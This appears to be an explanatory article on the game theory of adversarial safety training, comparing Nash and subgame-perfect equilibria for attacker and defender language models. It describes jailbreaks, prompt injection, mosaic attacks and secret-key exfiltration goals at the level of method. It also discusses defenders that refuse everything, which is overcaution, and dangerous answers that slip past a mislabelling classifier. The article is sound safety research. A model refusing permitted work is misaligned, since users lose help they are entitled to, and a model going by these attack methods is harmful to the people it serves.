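# Which equilibria make adversarial safety training safe when attacker and defender rewards are not exact opposites

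## Adversarial safety training as a game

Adversarial safety training is a method of making an AI model safer by training it against an attacker that searches for inputs on which it fails. The model being trained, called the defender, is usually a large language model, and the attacker is now often one too. Each side's reward depends on what the other does, so the training is a game in the mathematical sense. Game theory defines several kinds of equilibrium, or points where such a game settles, and they differ in how safe they guarantee the defender will be. These differences matter most when the attacker's reward is not the exact opposite of the defender's, which is the usual case in practice.

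### From red-teaming to joint training

The method grew out of red-teaming, which the US standards institute NIST defines in its glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". According to *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, an essay from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, the term became popular in the United States through Cold War military simulations, in which red stood for the enemy team and blue for the home team. Cybersecurity testers adopted the term for staged break-ins, and AI developers borrowed it from them.

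Testers usually attack a language model by writing prompts rather than by breaking into a system. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to violate its restrictions, for example by giving instructions for a crime. In a prompt injection, the attacker adds instructions that conflict with those of the model's developer or user, often by putting them in a web page or email that the model reads.

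People write such attacks slowly. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez and colleagues used a second language model to generate test prompts in bulk and a classifier to pick out the ones that had drawn a harmful reply. To remove the failures found this way, developers have to train the model on the attacks and reward it for resisting them. As Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues point out in *GPT-Red* (2026), a model trained on a fixed collection of attacks overfits to the patterns in that collection and remains vulnerable to an attacker who adapts. They therefore train the attacker and the defender together, so that the attacks change as the defender improves.

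GPT-Red is an attacker that OpenAI trained in this way. In each round, the training program draws a task for the defender, such as answering a question using some files, and a goal for the attacker, such as making the defender post a secret key to an outside address. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, revises it and submits a final version. Automatic checks throw out attacks that break the rules of the scenario. The defender then does its task with the attack in place, and graders score the result for each side. Reinforcement learning then updates both models, making outputs that earned a high reward more probable. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train its model GPT-5.6. According to the company's own summary of the work, *GPT‑Red* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections.

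Academic systems use a simpler round. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the attacker receives a seed request, which may be harmful or harmless, and rewrites it to mislead the defender. The defender responds, and a classifier labels the prompt as harmful or harmless and the response as both safe or unsafe and a refusal or an answer. A single model plays both attacker and defender. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of round but trains a separate model for each role.

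### Policies, best responses and equilibrium

The attacker sends a prompt x, and the defender returns a response y. The attacker's policy, π_A, gives the probability π_A(x) that the attacker sends x. The defender's policy, π_D, gives the probability π_D(y | x) that the defender responds to x with y. The defender's policy therefore specifies a response, or a random mixture of responses, for every possible prompt, including prompts that the attacker never sends. In game theory, these policies are called the players' strategies.

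Each combination of prompt and response earns the attacker a payoff r_A(x, y) and the defender a payoff r_D(x, y). What the attacker can expect from a pair of policies is the average over everything that may happen:

U_A(π_A, π_D) = Σ_x π_A(x) Σ_y π_D(y | x) r_A(x, y)

The defender's expected payoff, U_D, is the same sum with r_D in place of r_A.

A player's best response is a policy that earns it the most reward, given the other player's policy. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies that are best responses to each other, so neither player can gain by changing policy alone. Every game with finitely many actions has at least one Nash equilibrium if the players may randomise, and it may have many. An equilibrium need not be good for either player, let alone the public. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, which is an approximate version, neither player can gain more than a small amount ε by changing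 policy alone.

Game theorists also distinguish simultaneous games, in which the players choose without seeing each other's choice, from sequential games, in which one player moves first and the other observes the move. Red-teaming fits both descriptions. In any single exchange, the defender sees the prompt before responding. But a policy already specifies how to respond to each prompt, so one can equally well treat the players as choosing whole policies simultaneously. Wen and colleagues describe Liu and colleagues' game as simultaneous and their own as sequential, although the attacker and defender models interact in much the same way in both.

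The choice of description affects the standard that the defender must meet. In the simultaneous reading, a policy is a best response if it does as well as possible on average over the prompts that the attacker sends. A prompt with probability zero adds nothing to the sum above, however the defender would respond to it. In the sequential reading, every prompt starts its own small game, called a subgame, and Wen and colleagues require the defender to respond optimally in each one. Prompts that the attacker sends with positive probability in a given equilibrium are called on path, and the rest are called off path.

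The defender can also move before the attacker. *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (2025) models multi-turn conversations in which the defender commits to a response and the attacker sees it before choosing the next prompt.

### Why the rewards are seldom exact opposites

A game is zero-sum if r_A(x, y) = −r_D(x, y) for every prompt and response, so that whatever one player gains, the other loses. A general-sum game has no such restriction, so the players' interests may partly agree. Any pair of payoffs can be split into a part the players share, (r_A + r_D)/2, and a part on which they are opposed, (r_A − r_D)/2. In a zero-sum game, the shared part is zero everywhere.

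In training, attacker and defender rewards are rarely exact opposites. One reason is that an attacker rewarded only for success can find attacks that aren't worth defending against. Wallace and colleagues give no reward for attacks that break the rules of the scenario, and they reject jailbreak attempts that don't resemble a plausible conversation with a user. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft project, scores the attacker's prompts for coherence and for faithfulness to the original request. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel and colleagues, 2024) reduces the attacker's reward for long prompts, on the reasoning that real people are more likely to find short, simple attacks. These adjustments all apply to the attacker's reward, with no matching gain for the defender.

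Other reward terms exist because training goes badly without them. Attackers tend to settle on a few tricks and repeat them, so Hong and colleagues, in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), added a reward for novelty. Yu, Wen and colleagues, in *DACE* (2026), sort attacks into 120 cells, one for each combination of 12 categories of harm and 10 styles of attack, and give a bonus of up to 1 for a successful attack from a cell with few entries. They also reward the attacker for output in the correct format, and they describe the two additions as "making the game general-sum". Many methods also subtract a KL penalty from each player's reward for moving its policy's probabilities away from those of a reference model, and one player's penalty does not add to the other's reward.

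The defender must also be useful. Bullwinkel and colleagues mix harmless requests into the training and reward helpful answers to them, because without that reward a defender could do well by refusing everything. Wallace and colleagues reward the defender for completing its original task as well as for resisting the attack. If the attack fails but the defender does the task badly, both sides fall short of their goals, which cannot happen in a zero-sum game. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* that safety games are inherently non-zero-sum, and they design their rewards accordingly.

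The effect of these extra terms depends on their size relative to the reward for a successful attack. In the settings that Wen and colleagues report, the defender gets 1 for a safe response and −1 for an unsafe one, and gains or loses another 0.5 depending on whether it refused when it should have. The attacker gets the negative of this total, plus 0.5 for correct formatting or minus 0.5 for incorrect formatting. With a harmful request, a successful attack in the wrong format gets 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, while a failed attack in the right format gets −1.5 + 0.5 = −1. A successful attack therefore gets a higher reward than a failed one regardless of format, though a larger extra term could reverse that order.

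*Reflections and Fragments* (2026) gives a general result of this kind by splitting a training reward into a zero-sum core and a common term. If the common term varies by at most Δ, every ε-Nash equilibrium of the actual game is an (ε + Δ)-Nash equilibrium of the zero-sum core. This is reassuring when Δ is small. When Δ is as large as the prize itself, the bound can hold even if a player could gain the whole prize by changing strategy, so calling the result an approximate equilibrium means very little.

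### Three strengths of safety

Whether an equilibrium is safe depends on what counts as a safe defender. Let s(x, y) be the safety payoff of response y to prompt x, with zero as the lowest acceptable value. Liu and colleagues and Wen and colleagues both use this threshold, scoring unsafe responses below zero and refusals at zero or above. Let S(x) be the average of s(x, y) over the defender's responses to x. "Safe" can then mean at least three things.

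- A defender is safe on path if its expected safety payoff is acceptable on the prompts the attacker sends, that is, if Σ_x π_A(x) S(x) ≥ 0.
- A defender is safe at every prompt if S(x) ≥ 0 for every possible x, sent or not.
- A defender is safe in every response if s(x, y) ≥ 0 for every x and for every y that it gives with positive probability.

Safety in every response implies safety at every prompt, and safety at every prompt implies safety on path. Neither implication holds in reverse.

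Safety on path depends on both the defender and the particular attacker. A defender may withstand every attack from one attacker and still fail on a prompt which that attacker had no reason to send. OpenAI's figure of 0.05% is evidence about safety on path, because it concerns the prompts that GPT-Red writes. People who attack a model in public use are not bound by the penalties that shaped the attacker in training, so safety on path may then offer little protection.

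A guarantee of safety at every prompt can also allow dangerous responses, because it averages over the responses to each prompt. In the game of Liu and colleagues, payoffs run from −1 to 1, and good answers score above zero. Suppose a defender responds to some prompt with a decent answer worth 0.5 four times out of five, and with a dangerous answer worth −1 the rest of the time. Its average payoff is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, which is acceptable despite the dangerous answers. Wen and colleagues make this objection to guarantees that hold only in expectation. It seems decisive to me for a model that answers many people, because a person who receives a dangerous answer gets no benefit from the decent answers other people receive.

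A defender that refuses every request is safe in all three senses (on path, at every prompt and in every response), but nobody would want to use it. Wen and colleagues combine safety and usefulness in one reward. A defender that refuses a harmless request earns 1 for a safe response and loses 0.5 for the needless refusal, and the refusal counts as safe because the total of 0.5 is above zero. OpenAI makes the same point about measured robustness, noting that a model that does less is harder to attack but that its robustness is of no use. In what follows, "safe" therefore does not imply that a defender serves people with harmless requests well.

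### The two-prompt game

A small game illustrates the definitions. The attacker has two prompts. Prompt A is a harmful request in common wording, and prompt B is the same request in a form that hardly anyone would use. The defender sees the prompt and either refuses, for a payoff of 0, or answers unsafely, for a payoff of −1. The attacker earns 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 otherwise. *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* uses the same basic payoffs, with a jailbreak in place of an unsafe answer.

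So far the game is zero-sum. The general-sum version adds a penalty, similar to those on unnatural prompts, that subtracts 2 from the attacker's reward whenever it sends B, whether or not the attack succeeds.

| Prompt | Response | Defender's payoff (both versions) | Attacker's payoff, zero-sum version | Attacker's payoff, with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | Unsafe answer | −1 | 1 | 1 |
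| B | Refusal | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| B | Unsafe answer | −1 | 1 | −1 |

Let p be the probability that the attacker sends B, a the probability that the defender answers A unsafely, and b the probability that it answers B unsafely. The defender's expected payoff is −[(1 − p)a + pb] in both versions. The attacker's expected payoff is (1 − p)a + pb in the zero-sum version and (1 − p)a + pb − 2p with the penalty.

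No response in this game scores above 0, so a good response cannot offset a bad one. Safety at every prompt and safety in every response are therefore equivalent here, and both require a = b = 0. Safety on path requires only (1 − p)a + pb = 0. Both prompts are harmful requests, so usefulness is not a consideration.

The penalty does not change the defender's incentives. Adding 2 to the defender's reward each time B arrives would make the game zero-sum again without changing the defender's best responses, because it would receive the 2 however it responded. Any difference between the games with and without the penalty must therefore come from the attacker's choice of prompt. In the zero-sum game, the attacker's reward is highest where the defender is least safe, but with the penalty, the attacker's reward no longer tracks the defender's failures.

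The value of adversarial training depends on three questions, which arise in both versions of the game. First, which equilibrium concept guarantees a safe defender, and in which of the three senses? Liu and colleagues prove a guarantee for Nash equilibria of their zero-sum game, but it is not yet clear how much of it still holds after a change as simple as adding the penalty on B. Second, does training reach such an equilibrium, given that it only adjusts the two policies in small steps, based on the prompts and responses that actually occur? Third, if a game has several equilibria, some with a safe defender and some without, what determines which one training reaches?

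## The safety guarantee in zero-sum games

Liu and colleagues prove that if the attacker's reward is the exact opposite of the defender's, the defender is safe at every prompt in any Nash equilibrium, including prompts that the attacker never sends. Jaques, one of the colleagues, describes their game in *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety* (2025) as "pointing us in the right direction to a provably safe model". The proof takes only a few lines and relies mostly on the assumption that the rewards are exact opposites.

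### The theorem and its proof

Liu and colleagues prove the theorem for a simplified version of their training game. A reward model, trained to score responses, gives each prompt-response pair a score r(x, y) between −1 and 1. The defender receives this score and the attacker receives its negative. Unsafe responses score −1, safe responses score 0 or more, and a refusal always scores 0. According to the theorem, the defender's response to any prompt scores at least 0 at every Nash equilibrium.

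The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that at some Nash equilibrium the defender's response to a prompt x₀ scores −1.
2. An attacker that always sent x₀ would hold this defender to a payoff of −1.
3. The equilibrium attacker is a best response, so it does at least as well as the attacker that always sends x₀. Because the payoffs are exact opposites, the defender's equilibrium payoff must be −1 or lower.
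4. If the defender switched to refusing every prompt, its payoff would be 0, whatever the attacker sent.
5. The defender could therefore gain by changing policy alone, which is impossible at a Nash equilibrium. So there is no such prompt x₀.

These steps treat the defender's response to x₀ as fixed, but a language model usually samples its responses. The argument still works if we replace the fixed response's score with the average score S(x₀). If S(x₀) were negative, the attacker could hold the defender's payoff to S(x₀) or lower, and the defender would do better by refusing everything. The theorem therefore establishes that S(x) ≥ 0 for every prompt x, so responses to each prompt are safe on average, though individual responses may still be unsafe.

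Step 3 works because the payoffs are exact opposites, so the attacker's success is the defender's loss. If they weren't, the attacker's own payoff might lead it to avoid x₀, and the defender could get a good payoff even though its response to x₀ was still dangerous.

The exact scores of 0 and −1 matter less. Step 4 requires only a response that is always available and never scores below 0. If the reward model scored refusals at −0.1, the same argument would still guarantee an average of at least −0.1 at every prompt. The score for unsafe responses could be any negative number, although a smaller penalty would let one good answer offset a larger number of dangerous ones in the average.

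The theorem also assumes an accurate reward model, since "safe" here means only that the reward model gives a score of 0 or more. If the reward model scores some type of dangerous answer as safe, an equilibrium defender can give that answer to everyone. The attacker gains nothing by eliciting it, so neither player has a reason to change. Liu and colleagues train with a classifier called WildGuard and use other judges in some of their tests. Those judges can catch errors that only WildGuard makes, but not errors they share with it.

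Step 2 requires the attacker to be able to send any prompt. In training, the attacker rewrites seed requests and writes at most 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the theorem does not guarantee safety for longer prompts. The proof also assumes that each player can change its policy without affecting the other's, which a single model playing both roles cannot strictly do.

### Why the guarantee reaches prompts the attacker never sends

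Nothing in the proof requires the equilibrium attacker to send x₀. This follows from a general property of two-player zero-sum games, which is that their equilibria all give the same payoffs and are interchangeable. Let (A₁, D₁) and (A₂, D₂) be two equilibria, each consisting of an attacker's policy and a defender's policy, and let U be the defender's expected payoff. Then

U(A₁, D₁) ≤ U(A₂, D₁) ≤ U(A₂, D₂).

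The first inequality holds because an attacker facing D₁ cannot lower the defender's payoff by switching from A₁ to A₂. The second holds because a defender facing A₂ cannot raise its payoff by switching from D₂ to D₁. Swapping the labels 1 and 2 gives the same inequalities in the other direction, so all the payoffs are equal. This shared payoff is called the value of the game, v.

The pair (A₂, D₁) is also an equilibrium. No defender can get more than v against A₂, and no attacker can push D₁ below v, so neither player can gain by switching strategies. *Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Matrix Games Repeated Until Collision* (2023) proves both properties this way. In safety training, one can therefore judge a defender's policy on its own, because a policy from one equilibrium does equally well against the attacker from any other.

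*Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) expresses the same idea in terms of worst cases. In a two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium policy is a maximin policy, which means it maximizes the player's payoff against the worst possible opponent. A defender's worst opponent always sends the prompt with the lowest S(x), so an equilibrium defender has S(x) ≥ v at every prompt. If S(x) were below v at some prompt that the attacker never sent, the attacker would gain by starting to send it. The defender can always refuse, so v is at least 0, and Liu and colleagues' theorem follows.

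The value v also determines how far an equilibrium defender's responses can fall short of the best possible ones. Let m(x) be the highest score any response to x can earn. The defender sees the prompt before responding, so the attacker can do no better than to send the prompt with the lowest m(x), and v equals that minimum. The equilibrium defenders are exactly those with S(x) ≥ v at every prompt. S(x) can therefore fall below m(x) by as much as m(x) − v, which means the defender has to respond as well as possible every time on prompts where m(x) equals v.

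Suppose the best response to some harmful request is a refusal, so v = 0. The defender must never respond unsafely to that request, because no other response could bring its average score back up to 0. Now take a harmless question about cleaning products, where a good answer scores 1 and an answer recommending a poisonous mixture scores −1. A defender that gives each answer half the time averages 0, which is acceptable in equilibrium. A guarantee in expectation therefore permits unsafe responses only on prompts with m(x) > v, which in this simplified game are the prompts with useful safe answers. Wen and colleagues use a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which rules out these unsafe responses by requiring an optimal response to each prompt separately.

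The theorem holds in the zero-sum version of the two-prompt game. The attacker sends B with probability p, and the defender answers A and B unsafely with probabilities a and b. If a = 0 and b = 0.3, an attacker that sends only A earns 0 but would earn 0.3 by switching to B, so this is not an equilibrium even though the defender answers every prompt it receives safely. The attacker can always earn the larger of a and b, while the defender can always limit its loss to 0 by refusing. Every equilibrium therefore has value 0 and the same safe defender, with a = b = 0. There are infinitely many equilibria because p can be anything from 0 to 1.

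### Format and faithfulness rewards

The theorem applies to a game with opposite payoffs and no other rewards. In training, Liu and colleagues add two rewards. Both players earn one for keeping private reasoning separate from the public answer. The attacker also earns a faithfulness reward for preserving the intent of its seed request, which it receives if the classifier labels a rewritten harmful request harmful or a rewritten harmless request harmless.

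The theorem describes the defender at an equilibrium but does not guarantee that training reaches one, according to an appendix on its scope. The appendix also treats the extra rewards as constraints on the players. Both must use the correct format, the attacker must remain able to produce harmless prompts, and the defender must not refuse harmless requests. Within these constraints the payoffs are still exact opposites, and the appendix concludes that the theorem applies "verbatim".

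The proof does not quite work as written, because in step 4 the defender switches to refusing everything, which the constraint on refusals forbids. The proof can be repaired by having the defender switch instead to a policy that refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones safely, provided that such a policy exists. The guarantee then covers only the prompts that a permitted attacker could send.

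In practice, neural networks cannot satisfy such constraints exactly, so the training program penalises violations with a weight λ. As λ grows without limit, the penalised game approaches the constrained one. Liu and colleagues cite a standard result that, for a large but finite λ, the distance between the penalised game's equilibrium and the constrained equilibrium is bounded.

An ε-Nash equilibrium of the zero-sum game gives a weaker guarantee. The defender's payoff can be ε below what it would get by refusing, and the attacker might be able to lower that payoff by another ε by switching to a different prompt. The average score at a prompt can therefore be as low as −2ε. With ε = 0.01, a defender that otherwise refuses could respond unsafely to a harmful request 2% of the time. Someone who kept sending the request would then need 50 attempts on average to get an unsafe answer.

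For penalties on particular prompts, one can work out the effect exactly. Suppose that sending x costs the attacker c(x), which is never negative. Adding c(x) to the defender's payoff makes the game zero-sum again without changing the defender's best responses, as with the penalty in the two-prompt game. The guarantee then applies to S(x) + c(x), which must be at least 0 at every prompt. Therefore

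S(x) ≥ −c(x).

The guarantee holds in full for any prompt that carries no penalty for the attacker, however large the penalties on other prompts. If B carries a penalty of 0.3 in the two-prompt game, an equilibrium defender can answer it unsafely up to 30% of the time. A penalty of 1 or more removes the guarantee for B. Raising λ therefore gives the attacker more reason to avoid prompts that violate a constraint, and the defender less reason to handle them well.

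The two penalties in Liu and colleagues' system do not break the guarantee, however large they are, because the attacker can send any prompt without penalty when it has a suitable seed. The format penalty depends on how the attacker sets out its reasoning, not on the resulting prompt. The faithfulness penalty applies to a harmful prompt only if the attacker wrote it from a harmless seed, and the attacker receives harmful seeds as often as harmless ones. Penalties for length or unnatural wording depend on the prompt itself, so the guarantee may not survive them.

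The appendix omits the KL penalty, which Liu and colleagues apply to both roles with a weight of 0.01. This penalty is zero only for the reference model, so increasing its weight would pull both players back toward that model rather than toward a safe equilibrium.

Liu and colleagues argue that their penalties are strong enough in practice because the defender's rate of harmless responses settles near 100% during training. But that rate covers only the prompts the defender receives in training, so it is evidence of safety on path.

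Some extra rewards do no damage. *Reflections and Fragments* describes one kind for conversations of several turns, where each turn's extra reward is the change in a running score that tracks the state of the conversation. If the score's starting value and final value are each fixed across conversations, the extra rewards always add up to the same total. They give the players earlier feedback but leave every equilibrium unchanged. A penalty on particular prompts does not have this property, because the attacker can change its total by sending different prompts.

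### Safe defenders that refuse everything

Even when the guarantee holds in full, the equilibrium defender may be useless. *The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) shows that a defender that always refuses can be part of an equilibrium in Liu and colleagues' simplified game. If the attacker sends only malicious prompts, no response scores above 0, so refusing is a best response. The attacker cannot gain by changing its prompts either, because it earns 0 from every prompt when the defender always refuses.

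The same attacker is also in equilibrium with an ideal defender, which La Malfa and colleagues call an oracle. It refuses malicious prompts and gives the most helpful safe answer to every other prompt. The defender's expected payoff is 0 in both equilibria, as it must be if all equilibria of a zero-sum game have the same value, although La Malfa and colleagues present them as the lowest and highest payoffs the defender can reach. The two defenders differ only in how they respond to harmless requests, which this attacker never sends.

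Many equilibria lie between these extremes. The equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game form a convex set (*Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, 2018), so any weighted mixture of two equilibria is another equilibrium. A defender that refuses one third or two thirds of harmless requests and answers the rest perfectly is therefore also in equilibrium.

The problem can arise even if the attacker sends some harmless requests. La Malfa and colleagues show that when the attacker changes its policy, any given defender's payoff changes by at most twice the total variation distance between the old and new policies, which is the share of probability that has to move to turn one into the other. If an attacker that sends only malicious prompts moves 5% of its probability to harmless ones, this bound limits the rise in the defender's best possible payoff to 0.1, though the true maximum here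 is 0.05 because a perfect answer scores 1. Always refusing is then no longer an exact best response, but the defender has little to gain by improving on it.

*Reflections and Fragments*, whose authors include Liu and Jaques, extends the result to multi-turn conversations. It deals with mosaic attacks, in which the attacker splits a harmful request into fragments that look innocent on their own. In its safety game, the defender gets −1 if the conversation as a whole is harmful and 0 otherwise. Proposition 6.1 assumes that a conversation consisting only of refusals is never harmful. A defender that always refuses therefore gets 0, the highest possible payoff, against every attacker. The game has value 0, and the refusing defender is in equilibrium with any attacker.

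La Malfa and colleagues needed an attacker that concentrated on malicious prompts, because a helpful answer could earn a positive score in their game. Proposition 6.1 needs no such condition, because its safety game does not reward helpfulness. With no positive scores to offset a failure, every equilibrium defender must have a failure probability of exactly 0 against every attacker. However, the defender also has no incentive to be helpful.

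### Making refusal costly

One solution is to reward the attacker for provoking a needless refusal. Liu and colleagues do this in their actual training game, where the defender loses reward if it refuses a harmless request and the attacker gains the same amount. La Malfa and colleagues' result applies to the simplified game, in which a refusal always scores 0. Adding a payoff for needless refusals changes the analysis considerably.

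Wen and colleagues use the same type of reward. Suppose, for example, that the defender earns 1 for a safe response and loses 1 for an unsafe one. It also gains 0.5 for correctly choosing whether to refuse or answer, and loses 0.5 for choosing wrongly. It then gets 1.5 for refusing a harmful request or safely answering a harmless one, but only 0.5 for refusing a harmless one. The highest possible payoff is 1.5 at every prompt, so v = 1.5, and the defender can guarantee that much only by giving a best response to every prompt, every time. A defender that always refuses can guarantee itself only 0.5, because the attacker can send harmless requests. If we ignore the format and KL terms, every equilibrium defender in this game is safe in every response and never refuses a harmless request.

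This result is much stronger than the original theorem, but it requires the classifier to judge prompts and refusals as well as harmful responses. The defender must also be able to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The reward is the same for good and poor answers, as long as they are safe and not refusals. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that training on the game reward alone can make the model worse at ordinary conversation, so they add supervised training on examples of good responses.

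Other methods discourage refusal in different ways. Wallace and colleagues also reward the defender for its original task, so a defender that refuses everything loses reward on the equilibrium path, whatever attack the attacker chooses. Paulus and colleagues want the defender to deflect harmful requests by offering safe information on a related subject. Their game is general-sum, but in a zero-sum game where a deflection scored more than a refusal at every harmful prompt, v would be above 0 and always refusing could not be an equilibrium.

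*Reflections and Fragments* treats safety and usefulness separately instead of combining them in one reward. It considers only defenders with zero probability of failure against every attacker, so a helpful answer can never compensate for a dangerous one. Among these defenders, it looks for the one with the highest expected helpfulness in the worst harmless conversation. The zero-failure defenders are exactly the equilibrium defenders of the safety game, so this means choosing the most useful safe equilibrium.

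The paper solves this problem with what it calls a watchman, a mechanism that keeps a running record of the conversation and marks each point as safe or risky to answer. The defender refuses at risky points and answers at safe ones. This policy never fails if the watchman separates the two kinds of point perfectly and a conversation of refusals is harmless. To prove that it is also the most helpful zero-failure policy, the authors need several further assumptions:

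- Harmless users never need an answer at a risky point.
- Helpfulness adds up turn by turn, so giving a worse answer now can't lead to a better one later.
- Whenever a harmless conversation reaches a risky point, a malicious user could have reached a point that looks identical to the defender, and any real answer there would complete the harm.

The requirement of zero failure is hard to meet exactly. Language models normally assign some positive probability to every sequence of words, so a model that samples without restriction has some chance of producing a dangerous answer. A developer would have to restrict the model's outputs by other means or accept a small failure rate. A developer who accepts a small failure rate must again choose how much safety to give up for helpfulness.

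## Unsafe responses to prompts that are never sent

In the two-prompt game, the penalty on B creates a Nash equilibrium in which the defender would answer B unsafely every time. Suppose the attacker always sends A, and the defender refuses A but would answer B unsafely. Both players get 0. If the attacker switched to B, it would gain 1 for the unsafe answer but lose 2 to the penalty, for a total of −1. The defender already has its highest possible reward, so neither player can gain by changing policy alone.

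The game has infinitely many equilibria like this. The attacker earns a by sending A and b − 2 by sending B. Since a is at least 0 and b − 2 is at most −1, the attacker sends A in every equilibrium. The defender must then refuse A, so a = 0, but b can be anything from 0 to 1 because it doesn't affect the defender's payoff. All these equilibria are safe on path, but only the one with b = 0 is safe at every prompt. Both players earn 0 in all of them, so a developer can't tell from the training rewards whether the defender is safe at every prompt.

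### Where the zero-sum proof fails

The proof by Liu and colleagues compares the equilibrium attacker, π_A*, with an attacker π_A⁰ that always sends the prompt the defender handles badly. The defender keeps its equilibrium policy, π_D*. The key line is

U_D(π_A*, π_D*) ≤ U_D(π_A⁰, π_D*) = −1.

In the equilibrium above, π_A* sends A and π_A⁰ sends B. The left-hand side is therefore 0, and the inequality is false. A Nash equilibrium only guarantees that the attacker can't raise its own payoff by switching:

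U_A(π_A*, π_D*) ≥ U_A(π_A⁰, π_D*).

This is true here, since 0 ≥ −1. In a zero-sum game U_A = −U_D, so reversing the signs gives the inequality used in the proof. With the penalty, U_A = −U_D − 2p, and the same step gives only U_D(π_A*, π_D*) ≤ −1 + 2 = 1. This bound adds no constraint, because the defender can never earn more than 0. The last steps of the proof still show that the defender could earn 0 by refusing everything, but it already earns 0, so there is no contradiction.

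### Attackers who don't pay the penalty

The penalty applies only during training, so someone who attacks the finished model can send B and get an unsafe answer without a penalty. The payoffs are then 1 for the attacker and −1 for the defender, as in the zero-sum version. Exploitability, the amount a player could gain by switching to a best response, is zero for both players if the developer calculates it with the training rewards, but the attacker's is 1 if the developer leaves out the penalty.

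By the bound S(x) ≥ −c(x), an equilibrium defender's average payoff on prompt x can fall below 0 by at most the training penalty c(x). If sending x has a real cost k(x) for an outside attacker, that attacker gains at most c(x) − k(x). The attacker can therefore gain only if the penalty is higher than the real cost, which happens when the penalty overstates how hard the prompt is to produce.

Penalties on long or unnatural prompts can easily stop an attacker from sending prompts that would get unsafe responses. Wen and colleagues test their defender with several attacks, including GCG, an automated method that uses a model's gradients to find a suffix that makes the model comply with a harmful request. The suffix need not resemble anything a person would write, and finding it takes only computing time. A developer may reasonably decide that such attacks matter less than simple ones, but a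 defender can be in equilibrium and still be unable to resist them.

### Requiring a best response to every prompt

A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out the unsafe answer to B. In such an equilibrium, the players' policies form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including subgames that they never reach. In the red-teaming game, this gives two conditions:

1. For every prompt x, sent or not, the defender's response maximises its expected payoff given x.
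2. The attacker's choice of prompts maximises its expected payoff given the defender's policy.

Working backwards gives the only subgame-perfect equilibrium of the game with the penalty. After either prompt, a refusal earns the defender 0 and an unsafe answer earns it −1, so it must refuse. The attacker then earns 0 from A and −2 from B, so it sends A. The defender therefore also refuses outsiders who send B.

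| Game and equilibrium concept | Probability that the attacker sends B | Unsafe answers to A | Unsafe answers to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum, Nash | Anything from 0 to 1 | Never | Never |
| With the penalty, Nash | 0 | Never | Any rate from 0 to 1 |
| With the penalty, subgame-perfect | 0 | Never | Never |

The economist Reinhard Selten introduced subgame perfection in 1965. In *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975), he explained that it was meant to exclude "disequilibrium behavior" on unreached subgames. He also pointed out that it can't be detected in a game's normal form, a table that lists the payoffs for every pair of complete policies. For the two-prompt game, the table has two rows for the attacker's prompts and four columns for the defender's policies, but it doesn't show that the defender sees the prompt before responding.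 Whether red-teaming is described as simultaneous or sequential therefore matters in practice once the attacker has penalties of its own, because the unsafe answer to B can be identified as a mistake only in the sequential description.

The same requirement also applies to conversations. *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* treats every conversation history as the start of a subgame, so the defender must respond optimally no matter how the conversation reached that point.

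### Safety in every response

Wen and colleagues prove that a subgame-perfect equilibrium is safe in the strongest of the three senses. Their Theorem 3.2, published in February 2026, assumes that for every prompt the defender has some fallback response, such as a refusal, that earns it at least 0. It follows that every response the defender gives with positive probability, to any prompt, earns at least 0 and so counts as safe. The proof takes one prompt x at a time:

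1. The defender could always give the fallback response to x, which earns at least 0. Its equilibrium response is optimal, so it earns at least 0 on average.
2. Let M(x) be the highest payoff of any single response to x. No mixture of responses can average more than M(x), and the defender can earn exactly M(x) by always giving the best response. Its equilibrium average is therefore M(x).
3. Suppose the defender sometimes gave a response worth less than M(x). No other response is worth more than M(x), so nothing could make up the difference, and the average would fall below M(x). Every response it gives must therefore earn exactly M(x).
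4. By step 1, M(x) is at least 0, so every response the defender gives is safe.

Step 2 assumes that a best response exists, which is always true if the set of responses is finite. A limit on response length makes the set finite. MAGIC, the method Wen and colleagues built around the theorem, limits responses to 6,144 tokens.

The proof doesn't use the attacker's reward, so the theorem holds for any penalties or bonuses on the attacker, and even if the attacker plays badly. It does depend on the defender's reward, so a classifier that mislabels a dangerous answer as safe undermines this guarantee as it does the zero-sum one. The proof assumes that the defender's payoff depends only on the prompt and the response, but in MAGIC's training, the refusal reward also depends on the seed request, which the defender doesn't see.

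The defender in the earlier example answers a harmless question about cleaning products well half the time and dangerously half the time, for an average payoff of 0. A Nash equilibrium of the zero-sum game permits this. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the defender must always give the good answer, because that raises its payoff on this question from 0 to 1.

The Nash equilibrium allows the dangerous answers only because the attacker never sends the question. If the attacker sent it even occasionally, the defender could gain by always answering well.

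Nash equilibrium and subgame perfection differ much less under MAGIC's own rewards. A Nash equilibrium already requires an optimal response to every prompt, and the attacker's formatting reward doesn't change this because it doesn't favour one prompt over another. Subgame perfection adds more when the attacker has a reason to avoid certain prompts, or when the best possible response is better for some prompts than for others.

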